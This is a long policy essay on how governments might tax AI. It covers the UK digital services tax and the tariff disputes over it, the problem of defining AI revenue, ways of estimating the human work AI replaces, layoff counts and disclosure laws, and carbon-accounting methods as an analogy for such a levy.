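
| Profit margin | Profit on £100 of sales | Levy | Levy as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £40 | £3 | 7.5% |
| 10% | £10 | £3 | 30% |
| 2% | £2 | £3 | 150% |
| −20% | a loss of £20 | £3 | the loss grows to £23 |

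A company with a 2% profit margin has to respond to the tax by raising its prices, cutting its costs or leaving the market. A highly profitable search engine can easily absorb the same tax rate. A country that wants to tax AI companies while they grow has to decide whether to copy Britain's relief for loss-making companies. If it does, those companies pay nothing, and the levy loses its main advantage over a tax on profits. If it doesn't, it taxes companies that are spending more than they earn.

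The relief would also bring back arguments about costs. Suppose an AI company earns £400 million from UK users, spends £100 million on running its models for them and makes 5% of its worldwide sales in the UK. Its UK margin before training costs is 75%. If it can also deduct 5% of a £10 billion training bill, it has a UK loss of £200 million and owes nothing. The Treasury's review describes revenue taxes as "inherently less susceptible" to schemes that manipulate costs, but this advantage applies only to companies that don't claim the relief.

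### What the tax raised and who paid it

The UK tax raised £380 million in 2021–22, compared with an official forecast of £275 million. Receipts then rose every year, to £576 million, £678 million and £808 million, and reached £944 million in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). At the tax's 2% rate, that implies about £47 billion of taxable revenue. Setting the tax up cost £6.3 million.

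The forecast had allowed for some avoidance, but the tax office has found no avoidance or fraud. Its disputes with companies have mostly been over mistakes or the meaning of the rules. This is good evidence that revenue works as a unit, but very few companies pay the tax. City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax* reports that 18 companies paid in the first year, and that five of them supplied about 90% of the money. The number had risen to 25 by 2023–24. Tax officials can talk to 25 companies individually, but they couldn't do that with every software firm that has added a chatbot.

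Some of the companies passed the tax on. In 2020 Amazon raised its fees for UK marketplace sellers by 2%, and Google added a 2% charge to the price of advertisements shown in the UK. A seller who had been paying Amazon £15 on a £100 sale now paid 30 pence more, which equals the tax on £15. Amazon's own retail sales were not subject to the tax, so it put some of Amazon's smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

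The review acknowledges that some groups passed on costs but doesn't estimate how much. AI providers could pass on a levy just as easily. The review finds no sign of serious harm to the market, since British spending on online advertising exceeded £35 billion in 2024 and each of the three kinds of service had more users than in 2019. It acknowledges that this isn't conclusive, because the market might have grown faster without the tax.

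### Tariff threats and repeals

American retaliation, rather than avoidance, has been the main threat to digital services taxes. Of the 51 groups within the scope of the UK tax, 32 are American, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Digital Services Tax Mainly Hits US Companies, Data Shows* (2025). The US government regards this as discrimination. TaxWatch replies that at least one large British online retail platform pays too, and that digital services taxes also apply to Chinese companies such as ByteDance.

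Between 2019 and 2021, as Wossnig recounts, the United States investigated digital taxes in the UK, France, Italy and several other countries. It decided on tariffs of 25% but suspended them while governments negotiated. President Trump renewed the pressure in 2025, and several countries conceded. India, which had ended its 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024, ended its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025. Canada cancelled its 3% tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. Italy agreed to reform its tax.

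In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax. The threat came a day after the European Union ratified its trade deal with the United States, and Brussels refused to back down, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. By August, with the administration insisting that the threat was "not a bluff", Britain was less firm. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, calls its response a concession. Britain softened because its tax raises less than £1 billion a year, while it sells around £60 billion of goods to the United States.

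In a letter of September 2026, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaign groups urged the prime minister to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so extending the tax would probably provoke the same dispute over a growing amount of money. Amodei's and Schatz's levies avoid that problem because the United States would mostly be taxing its own companies.

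The UK has always described its digital services tax as temporary and wants to replace it with an international agreement known as Pillar One. The target date has slipped from 2024 to 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025). Pillar One would share out profits instead of taxing revenue. A quarter of a multinational's profit above a 10% margin would go to the countries where it makes its sales, as Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* explains.

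Under Pillar One, a company with $10 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit would have $1 billion of profit above the 10% margin. Countries would share the right to tax a quarter of that, or $250 million. A country with a tenth of the company's sales could tax $25 million, which would raise $6.25 million at a 25% rate. A 2% tax on the same country's $1 billion of sales would raise $20 million. The tax under Pillar One would never exceed a company's profit, but it would raise nothing from AI companies that make losses. Pillar One has also stalled, mainly over American objections.

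### Which revenue is AI revenue

Much of the British design would work for AI. A government could keep the two thresholds, the exempt amount and the single annual return for each corporate group. Assigning revenue to the user's country would be harder. If a London law firm buys £1 million of model access and 40% of its staff work in Britain, the UK share could reasonably be £400,000. But if the buyer is a software firm in Dublin that builds the model into an app, the model's maker may see only a server in Ireland, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the buyer's location or that of the app's users counts.

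The hardest part is deciding which revenue comes from AI. Until January 2025 Google sold its Gemini assistant to business customers as an extra, for $20 a month on top of a $12 office package. It then put Gemini into the package and raised the price to $14. There are at least three defensible answers to how much of that $14 is AI revenue:

| Method | AI revenue per month | Levy at 3% |
|---|---|---|
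| Count the whole package | $14.00 | 42 cents |
| Split the price in proportion to the old separate prices | $8.75 | 26 cents |
| Count only the price increase | $2.00 | 6 cents |

The middle method resembles what accountants already do with bundles. It requires knowing the price of each part when sold separately, but Google stopped selling the extra separately, so the $20 price becomes less relevant every year. A company could also stop selling AI separately to pay less tax, without changing what the AI does. India's telecom companies argued with their government for more than a decade over which revenue counted towards a licence fee, even though they knew which calls they had carried.

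Often there isn't even an old price to start from. On a social network, AI chooses which posts and advertisements people see, and the advertiser pays a single price for the result. Without the AI, the business would earn far less, but it would still have the network and its users' attention. One could argue that nearly all of the revenue comes from AI, or that none of it does.

The UK's tax largely avoids this problem by naming services, not technologies. Everything a search engine earns from UK users counts, whatever software produces the results. An AI levy could likewise name chatbots, coding agents and paid access to models. That would work well for a company that sells little else, but Microsoft and Google would have a strong incentive to sell AI as part of an office package instead of as a named service. A government could remove the incentive by taxing all software at the same rate,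 as Chicago does, but the tax would then also cover software without AI, such as ordinary spreadsheets.

Revenue taxes also add up when one company sells to another. Suppose a model's maker charges a coding-tool firm $60, and that firm charges its customer $100. A 3% levy on each sale takes $4.80. If one company makes both the model and the tool, the levy applies only to the final sale and takes $3. The UK review notes this risk and says that the low rate was partly meant to limit it. A high threshold also limits it. If the coding-tool firm is too small to pay, the two firms owe $1.80 in total, which is less than the integrated company owes. The levy can therefore favour or penalise mergers depending on the size of the firms, and neither effect has much to do with AI.

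### Wossnig's simulated economy

Despite these difficulties, a tax on revenue may reach income that other units miss. Wossnig's simulation, which supports taxing AI where the customer is, models 2,000 households in a country that increasingly automates its work. Robots do routine jobs, and AI from a foreign company does office jobs. The foreign company charges more than the AI costs to run and takes the difference as a licence fee, equal to about 13% of the country's output. The local business deducts that fee from its profit, so corporate tax collects little from it.

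Wossnig then tries different taxes on this economy, in which the owner reinvests its fees in local companies:

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Local capital owned by foreigners at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the fee | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI earnings in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

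Moving most of the AI servers abroad makes almost no difference to what the levy collects, because it is charged on value earned in Britain, wherever the servers are. This answers the complaint that a local tax just drives computing offshore, but, as Wossnig acknowledges, the result follows from how the tax base is defined.

Wossnig's 10% levy applies to the value that AI adds, not to gross sales, so its rate isn't comparable with Amodei's 3% or the UK's 2%. The levy's yield implies a base of 37% of output, nearly three times the licence fee, so most of the money must come from AI's ordinary earnings. The 30% tax on fees sent abroad is aimed much more directly at the foreign owner's surplus, though tax treaties usually cap such taxes well below that rate.

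The model contains no tokens, and Wossnig doesn't simulate a compute tax either. The claim that token and compute taxes largely miss the surplus rests on an analogy with robots, whose owners earn an ordinary return on machines that competitors can also buy. The analogy is plausible for a fixed charge per token, but not for a percentage surcharge, which is nearly a revenue levy.

Other results depend on how the foreign owner behaves. If it supplies less AI when its earnings are taxed, output settles at about 78% of the untaxed level. Revenue still rises as the levy's rate increases to 40%, partly because Wossnig caps the damage that the tax can do in each period. If the owner can book its fees in a low-tax country, a package of taxes on AI and robots brings in revenue equal to 5.3% of output instead of 7.6%. If the owner spends its fees on the country's exports instead of shares, foreign ownership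 falls to zero even without a tax.

The largest assumption is that AI companies will eventually charge far more than their costs, leaving a surplus to tax. Wossnig sets this mark-up at a quarter of the value produced in office work, but doesn't estimate it from AI firms' accounts. The firms' current losses don't rule out a future mark-up of this kind, but cheap open-weight models could. In the simulation, enough competition eliminates the mark-up. Foreign ownership then stops growing, customers keep the gain, and the government has almost nothing to collect from the owner.

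## Estimating the human work that AI replaces

Competition could erase AI companies' profits, but workers replaced by AI would still be unemployed, and the government would still have lost the payroll tax on their wages. A levy on task substitution, meaning AI doing work that a firm would otherwise have paid a person to do, would target that loss by charging the firm according to the wages it saves.

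Taxing AI on the wages it replaces is meant to keep employers from choosing AI over a person just to avoid payroll tax. Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 and the employer owes 10% payroll tax, so the clerk costs $44,000. An AI service that does the same work costs $42,000. The employer saves $2,000 by switching, even though the AI costs $2,000 more than the clerk before tax. If the employer also owes 10% of the wages the AI replaces, the AI costs $46,000 and the clerk keeps the job. An AI service priced at $30,000 would still be cheaper than the clerk, at $34,000 after tax. Irwin and colleagues define a robot tax by its aim of taxing automated and human labour at roughly the same rate.

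### The number nobody can record

To set the bill, officials would need to estimate the replaced wages:

replaced wages = tasks done by AI × human hours per task × replacement share × hourly wage

The replacement share is the fraction of those tasks that the firm would otherwise have paid a person to do. Take a call centre whose AI resolves a million queries a year. A clerk would need six minutes for each query and earns $20 an hour. The levy is 10% of replaced wages:

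| Replacement share | Hours replaced | Full-time jobs | Wages replaced | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 60% | 60,000 | 30 | $1,200,000 | $120,000 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 45 | $1,800,000 | $180,000 |

The company can get the number of queries from its software logs, the six minutes from its old call records and the wage from its payroll. If all three figures were 10% too high, the levy would be about a third too high. Raising the replacement share from 10% to 90% would multiply the levy by nine, and the company has no record of that share because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. Some customers ask a chatbot questions they would never have waited on hold to ask. Others would have found the answer on the company's website or given up.

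An auditor could compare the call centre with its own past. Suppose clerks handled 1.2 million queries in the year before the AI arrived and handle 700,000 now. If demand for help would otherwise have stayed the same, the AI replaced clerks on 500,000 of its million queries, or 50%. If a troublesome new product would have raised the number of queries by 20% anyway, the share is 74%. If a better website would have cut it by 20%, the share is 26%. The company would probably argue for 26%. Carbon credits depend on a similar guess about what would otherwise have happened. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time, since after ten years nobody can say how many clerks the company would have employed.

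### What AI could do and what people use it for

Exposure scores rate how much AI could help with the tasks that make up each occupation. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. The researchers estimated that a model alone could do this for about 15% of US workers' tasks, and that models built into other software could do it for 47% to 56%.

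For the International Labour Organization's 2025 index, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues scored nearly 30,000 tasks for exposure to generative AI, using a survey of 1,640 Polish workers, experts' judgements and AI predictions. They found that one worker in four worldwide has a job with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed group. Such scores help in deciding which occupations to watch, but they can't be used to calculate a tax bill, because two call centres get the same score even if only one has bought any AI.

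Usage data from AI firms are closer to what happens at work than estimates of what AI could do. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, compared the two. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but people's use of Claude covered only 33%. To estimate displacement risk from usage, they gave full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which a person and the model work together. The half weight is a reasonable guess for research, but companies would dispute it if it were written into a tax law.

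The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index classed 45% of conversations in the Claude app as automation, in which the user hands over a task, and 52% as collaboration. These labels describe the interaction, so a conversation can count as automation without replacing anyone's work, as when an engineer has Claude write a small tool that nobody would have paid for. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would otherwise have skipped 27% of the work they did with Claude. If they are right, at most 73% of that work replaced human work. This evidence is unusually direct, but the respondents were guessing about their own work and are employed by a company that makes AI.

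### Tests on paid work

Tests can show whether AI does a job well enough for someone to pay for it. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

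The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans, that took people 29 hours on average. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced work a client would accept on 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since, but this result and GDPval's came out within weeks of each other and still differed nearly twentyfold. One reason is that GDPval's tasks are shorter, about seven hours on average, and come with full instructions.

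These tests give good figures for human hours per task because their makers recorded how long the work took. But like METR's time horizons, they measure what AI can do when asked, not how much human work it replaces. Even if a model passes every call-centre test, it replaces no clerks until a call centre uses it, and the company may then keep its clerks and answer more queries.

### 208,000 layoffs

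Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They included a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar count, which reached 214,218 by November 2026, including 20,992 in November alone, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Its total through October was therefore about 193,000, which is 15,000 fewer than Goldman's figure, even though both counts began in 2023.

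The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The thirtyfold drop from May to October does not reflect an equal drop in AI's usefulness. If employers had owed the government $4,000 for each of these layoffs, or 10% of the clerk's wage, it would have collected $154 million for May and $5 million for October.

Counting the job cuts that employers attribute to AI can overstate its effect. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's count records the reasons employers give. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that cuts are due to AI rather than falling sales. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that mass replacement of workers isn't visible in the labour data. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that does none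 of their work. Some announced cuts are planned for years ahead. For example, Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) describes Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

The count can just as easily understate the effect. Lichtenberg notes that it misses hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. A Stanford study from August 2026 estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than expected (Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). That gap could arise without layoffs if companies hired fewer young people.

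Recessions add to the undercount. Goldman finds that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company that waits for a recession to dismiss its clerks can truthfully blame the economy for the layoffs, even if AI takes over all the clerks' calls.

The reasons employers give for layoffs also depend on who is asking. Since March 2025, New York's notice form for large layoffs has had a box to tick if technology or automation contributed. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Over much the same period, employers nationwide publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI.

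### Robot taxes in law

Oberson's imputed salary for machines is the tax closest to the formula. To make it workable, officials would probably set standard values for each industry. At six minutes per query, a 60% share and $20 an hour, each query that the AI resolves would count as $1.20 of replaced wages, and a 10% levy would be 12 cents. An auditor could check that easily, but the tax would in effect be a charge per query. A company whose chatbot mostly answers questions that nobody would have phoned about would pay the same per query as one whose chatbot had replaced all its call centre staff.

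Governments could instead charge employers for layoffs. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a displaced worker surcharge among the ways to tax employers for automating. Irwin and colleagues rate a levy triggered by automation-related layoffs as hard to audit, and New York's form supports that rating. If governments charged for every layoff, they wouldn't need to determine whether automation caused it. US states already do something similar with unemployment insurance, for which employers generally pay a higher rate if their former staff claim more benefits. But a general layoff tax would also fall on a restaurant that closed after a flood, and it would make employers more cautious about hiring.

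A milder approach is to reduce tax breaks for automation, as South Korea did from 2018 in what became known as the world's first robot tax. Companies could claim a tax credit of 3% to 7% of the cost of automation equipment, depending on their size, and the government cut the credit by up to two percentage points. For a company whose credit fell from 3% to 1%, a $1 million machine became $20,000 more expensive. Officials didn't have to count displaced workers, because the credit already defined which equipment qualified.

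The evidence on the effect is thin. Faivre and Cen, who cite the favourable evaluation, describe the policy as "an automation-investment tax credit", so it is unclear whether the credit or the cut helped employment. If the credit helped, the finding counts against robot taxes. Either way, a change of two percentage points is weak evidence of how employment would respond to a levy that adds nearly 10% to the price of the $42,000 AI service.

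### How far US tax law favours machines

Much of the argument for robot taxes assumes that tax law already favours machines. The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They put the effective US tax rate at about 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software, as Michel (2026) reports in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute. In the 2020 paper's model, moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

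The 5% reflects a 2017 law that let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. The full deduction was due to expire when the three economists wrote, and it began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in 2025. Companies can now also immediately deduct the cost of domestic research and new factory buildings.

Michel thinks the estimate was wrong from the start, because companies deduct wages immediately too. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that spends $100,000 on either a machine or wages now cuts its tax by $21,000 that year. The main remaining difference for the company is the employer's share of payroll tax, which is $7,650 on $100,000 of wages. Michel argues that workers bear this tax through lower pay, so it doesn't push companies towards machines.

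Michel's point about deductions is good, but the payroll tax argument is weaker because it holds only as far as wages can adjust. A call centre that pays the minimum wage can't lower wages to offset the tax. If payroll tax is the only bias, a levy of 7.65% of replaced wages would remove it. Closing the whole gap between 25% and 5% would require a far higher levy.

### When layoffs hurt other firms

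The argument about lost sales in Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) does not depend on any bias in tax law.

Suppose ten similar companies can each save $10,000 by replacing a worker with AI. Each replaced worker's lost spending reduces the ten companies' combined profits by $20,000, or $2,000 each. A company that replaces one worker gains $8,000 overall, so it goes ahead. The other nine lose $18,000 between them. If all ten do the same, each saves $10,000 and loses $20,000. A charge of $18,000 per replaced worker would make each company bear the full cost of its decision, and none would replace anyone.

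The argument depends on displaced workers struggling to find new jobs, and on nobody else spending the money that companies save. If prices fall and customers spend the difference elsewhere, much of the lost demand returns. The argument is therefore stronger for a sudden wave of layoffs than for a slow change. Acting on it would also mean charging per replaced worker, so officials would again have to estimate the replacement share.

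### What employers would have to report

Several US bills would collect information on job losses without taxing them. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained for reasons "substantially due" to AI. They would also report jobs they had decided not to refill because of AI, but only if someone had held the job during the previous quarter. The department would decide which private companies must also report. The bill sets no penalty for false or missing reports.

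The bipartisan *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) would add AI to the notices that federal law requires before a mass layoff. If AI was a substantial factor, the employer would have to estimate the percentage of job losses it caused, which is close to the replacement share. The bill would accept any estimate made in good faith.

California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states with disclosure rules. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects on hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August,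 the bill's supporters were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

### Four ways to replace thirty clerks

Suppose four listed companies each end up using AI for work that would otherwise need 30 clerks. A layoff charge of $4,000 per worker would treat them very differently, and so would the Clarity Act:

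| What the company did | Layoff charge | Jobs reported under the Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed 30 clerks and blamed AI | $120,000 | 30 |
| Let 30 clerks leave and didn't replace them | $0 | up to 30 |
| Ended a contract with an outside call centre | $0 | 0 |
| Started with AI and never hired clerks | $0 | 0 |

Call centres lose staff quickly, so letting people leave is an easy way to avoid the charge. If 30% of clerks leave each year and the company replaces none of them, it will have about half its original clerks after two years, without any layoffs. The Clarity Act would cover some of these departures if the company admitted that AI was the reason it didn't replace the clerks. It would not cover the clerks a growing company would have hired for new positions.

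The company that dismissed its clerks could also change its explanation of why it did so. At present it might gain from telling investors that AI replaced them. If it had to pay $4,000 for each worker replaced by AI, it would save $120,000 by calling the dismissals a reorganisation, and a tax office would struggle to prove otherwise.

When a company replaces contracted work with AI, the layoffs happen at the contractor. A call centre might dismiss 30 clerks and truthfully give the loss of a customer as the reason, while the company that switched to AI dismisses nobody. If the clerks worked in another country, neither US layoff notices nor the Clarity Act would cover them.

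New firms are the hardest case because they have no earlier workforce to compare with. Officials could compare them with similar firms that employ clerks, but as an industry automates, fewer such firms remain and the standard number of clerks falls. Taxing only firms that once had employees would favour new firms over rivals that have hired people for years. It would also give every employer a reason to hire fewer people now, since each new clerk could add to a future tax bill.

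### An estimate for statistics

These weaknesses do much less harm in statistics than in a tax bill. A labour ministry can publish a range, such as 10,000 to 90,000 hours replaced, and improve it the following year, while a tax office has to choose one number and defend it in court. Companies also have less reason to hide job losses if reporting them costs nothing, though bad publicity would still discourage some from reporting.

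Statisticians can also study a sample of workplaces closely. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used records of about 5,000 customer support workers who received an AI assistant at different times. It compared workers who had the assistant with those who didn't yet, and found that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. At that rate, solving the same number of problems would take 13% fewer hours. A ministry could also track staffing at such workplaces to learn how many of the saved hours became lost jobs. That would give an average replacement share for call centres, which is good enough for planning retraining but unfair as a basis for taxing any one company.

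Better surveys would help estimate how many people companies don't hire because of AI. In March 2026 a group of senators asked for federal labour surveys to include questions on how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026).

The PREPARE Act would also invite AI companies to share anonymised usage data with the Labor Department. The bill limits the government to statistical uses of the data and explicitly bars using it for regulatory enforcement. AI companies know the most about which tasks people give their models, and they would have little reason to volunteer that information if it could raise their customers' taxes.

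## How carbon accounting puts unlike activities on one scale

Governments already collect large sums based on estimates. Most factories in the European Union's emissions trading system calculate their carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from the fuel they burn, rather than measuring them in the chimney, and pay based on the result. Carbon accounting also puts different gases on one scale, much as a single AI charge would have to cover both a chatbot and an agent that moves money.

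The common unit is the tonne of CO2 equivalent, which takes two conversions:

activity data × emission factor = tonnes of each gas

tonnes of each gas × warming weight = tonnes of CO2 equivalent

Activity data are quantities such as fuel burned. An emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of activity. The warming weight is the energy a tonne of the gas absorbs over a chosen period, divided by the energy a tonne of CO2 absorbs over the same period. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Understanding Global Warming Potentials* gives methane a weight of 27 to 30 over 100 years and 81 to 83 over 20 years.

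Suppose a data centre generates its own electricity from natural gas and can choose between engines and turbines. The engines need less gas, but half a tonne of methane escapes unburnt for every terajoule (TJ) of fuel. Burning a terajoule releases about 56 tonnes of CO2. With methane weights of 30 and 83, a year's emissions are:

| | Engines | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Gas burned | 1,000 TJ | 1,400 TJ |
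| CO2 | 56,000 t | 78,400 t |
| Methane | 500 t | almost none |
| CO2 equivalent over 100 years | 71,000 t | 78,400 t |
| CO2 equivalent over 20 years | 97,500 t | 78,400 t |

The engines look cleaner than the turbines over 100 years but dirtier over 20. Methane lasts about a decade in the air and CO2 far longer, so the choice of period depends on how much a government cares about warming soon compared with warming later, which better measurement can't settle. Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, quote the UN's climate science panel, which "does not recommend the use of any specific emissions metric" because the best one depends on the policy goal.

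Lynch, Cain and colleagues argue that any fixed weight can mislead, because warming from methane depends mostly on whether emissions are rising or falling. Under their alternative, as Collins and Frame present it, a new and lasting source of one tonne of methane a year counts as 108 tonnes of CO2 a year for its first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. This method tracks temperature better, but it gives a long-established cattle farm a much lower count than a new one with the same herd.

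In May 2026, New York's legislature changed how the state converts other greenhouse gases into CO2 equivalents. The state's 2019 climate law compared gases by the warming they cause over 20 years, and the amended law uses 100 years, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026). A tonne of methane used to count as 84 tonnes of CO2 and will probably now count as 27.9. The amendment also stopped counting emissions released in other states while producing the fossil fuels that New York imports.

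Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) compares the state's old accounting method with the UN's, which is close to the new one. The state's emissions in 2023 were 354 million tonnes by the old method and 191 million by the UN's. For the same fuel use, the reduction since 1990 is 14.8% by the old method and 24% by the UN's.

### From estimate to bill

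The EU trading system avoids most of the argument about methane because, for fuel burned on land, it counts only CO2. Its monitoring rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), are mainly about making the estimate hard to dispute. Each operator writes a monitoring plan describing its fuels, meters and calculations, and a public authority must approve the plan and any significant change to it. The operator must also keep records that let an outsider reproduce the result.

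The required accuracy depends on the size of the plant. The accuracy levels, called tiers, usually require the quantity of fuel burned to be measured to within 7.5% at the loosest and 1.5% at the strictest. Plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year generally have to meet the strictest tier for their main fuels, while smaller plants can use a looser one. Plants above 500,000 tonnes have the least room for exceptions. At €80 a tonne, a 1.5% error at a plant emitting a million tonnes is worth €1.2 million, and a 7.5% error at a plant emitting 20,000 tonnes €120,000.

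An operator can ask for an exception if better measurement would cost too much. The authority compares the cost with this benefit:

reduction in uncertainty × average annual emissions × €80

If a new meter would cut the uncertainty from 5% to 2.5% on a fuel that causes 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year, the benefit is €200,000 a year, so a meter costing €150,000 a year is reasonable. For a fuel that causes 10,000 tonnes, the benefit is only €20,000, so the operator can keep the old meter. A token levy could use the same test. For a provider that owes $10 million a year, the same cut in uncertainty would justify spending up to $250,000 a year on better records.

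An accredited outside verifier then checks the year's figures. The operator submits the verified report by the end of March and hands over one allowance, or permit, for each tonne by the end of September. For each missing allowance it pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowance. If it submits no verified report, the authority makes a "conservative" estimate, which the regulation defines as using assumptions that avoid any underestimate.

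The EU's carbon border levy, a separate charge on imports such as steel and cement, shows how hard it is to choose such defaults. An importer without verified figures uses a default based on average emissions in the country of origin, plus a mark-up. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* gives the general mark-up as 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. Suppose a country's steel averages 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, so the default with a 30% mark-up is 2.6 tonnes. With the levy fully phased in and carbon at €80, a mill that emits 1.8 tonnes saves its customers €64 per tonne of steel by reporting its emissions, while a mill that emits 3 tonnes has a reason not to report, because doing so would cost its customers an extra €32.

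A default set at the plain average would be worse, since every mill with above-average emissions could use it to understate them. The norm rates that Irwin and colleagues propose for tokens would have the same weakness without a mark-up. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), a Norwegian page that reproduces the regulation's reasoning, explains that under the border levy, importers who say they don't know where a material came from must use the value of the country with the highest emissions.

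In July 2026 the Commission corrected its own default values for some Taiwanese steel and added missing ones for several other countries. It blamed copying errors made while staff rushed to finish the tables for January, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026). The corrections apply retroactively. An AI regulator with a table of factors for hundreds of models would need a similar procedure for correcting bills.

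### One tonne in four reports

The trading system charges for a tonne once, at the plant that burns the fuel, but company climate reports count it more than once. Most of these reports follow the GHG Protocol, a set of private standards that many governments now build on. It sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, scope 2 covers emissions from making the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products.

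Suppose a power station emits 1,000 tonnes to supply a data centre. A model provider rents the data centre, and a software firm uses the model in its coding tool:

| Company | Scope | Tonnes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | 1 | 1,000 |
| Data centre operator | 2 | 1,000 |
| Model provider | 3 | 1,000 |
| Software firm | 3 | 1,000 |

The reports add up to 4,000 tonnes, though only 1,000 tonnes entered the atmosphere. Counting the same emissions four times is useful in a report because each company can help reduce them. The power station can change its fuel, the data centre can move, the provider can make its model more efficient and the software firm can choose another model. But at €80 a tonne, a tax on all four reports would charge €320,000 for damage priced at €80,000, and the provider could cut the total by a quarter by buying the data centre, without reducing emissions.

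AI statistics could likewise let a cloud company, a provider and a deployer all report the same tokens, as long as nobody added the three figures together. But a levy has to make one of them the taxpayer.

### What counts as clean electricity

For scope 2, companies that have contracts for particular sources of electricity have to report both a location-based and a market-based figure. A data centre that uses 100 million kWh a year on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kWh has a location-based figure of 40,000 tonnes. If it also buys certificates for 100 million kWh from a solar farm, its market-based figure is zero, even though it also runs at night, when the solar farm produces nothing.

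A proposal published in October 2025 would have made large companies match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, using only certificates from sources that could plausibly deliver power to them. If the solar farm covered 45% of the data centre's use on that basis, 55 million kWh would remain. The company would have to multiply that remainder by an emissions factor that excludes clean power other customers had already claimed. If the factor were 500 grams per kWh, the market-based figure would be 27,500 tonnes.

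GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and low support for hourly matching. Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, reports that only 22% of respondents strongly favoured it. Many opponents argued that the market-based figure is supposed to describe what a company buys, not which electrons it uses, and that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power. Supporters replied that certificates should help finance new clean power, and some wanted to accept only certificates from newer projects.

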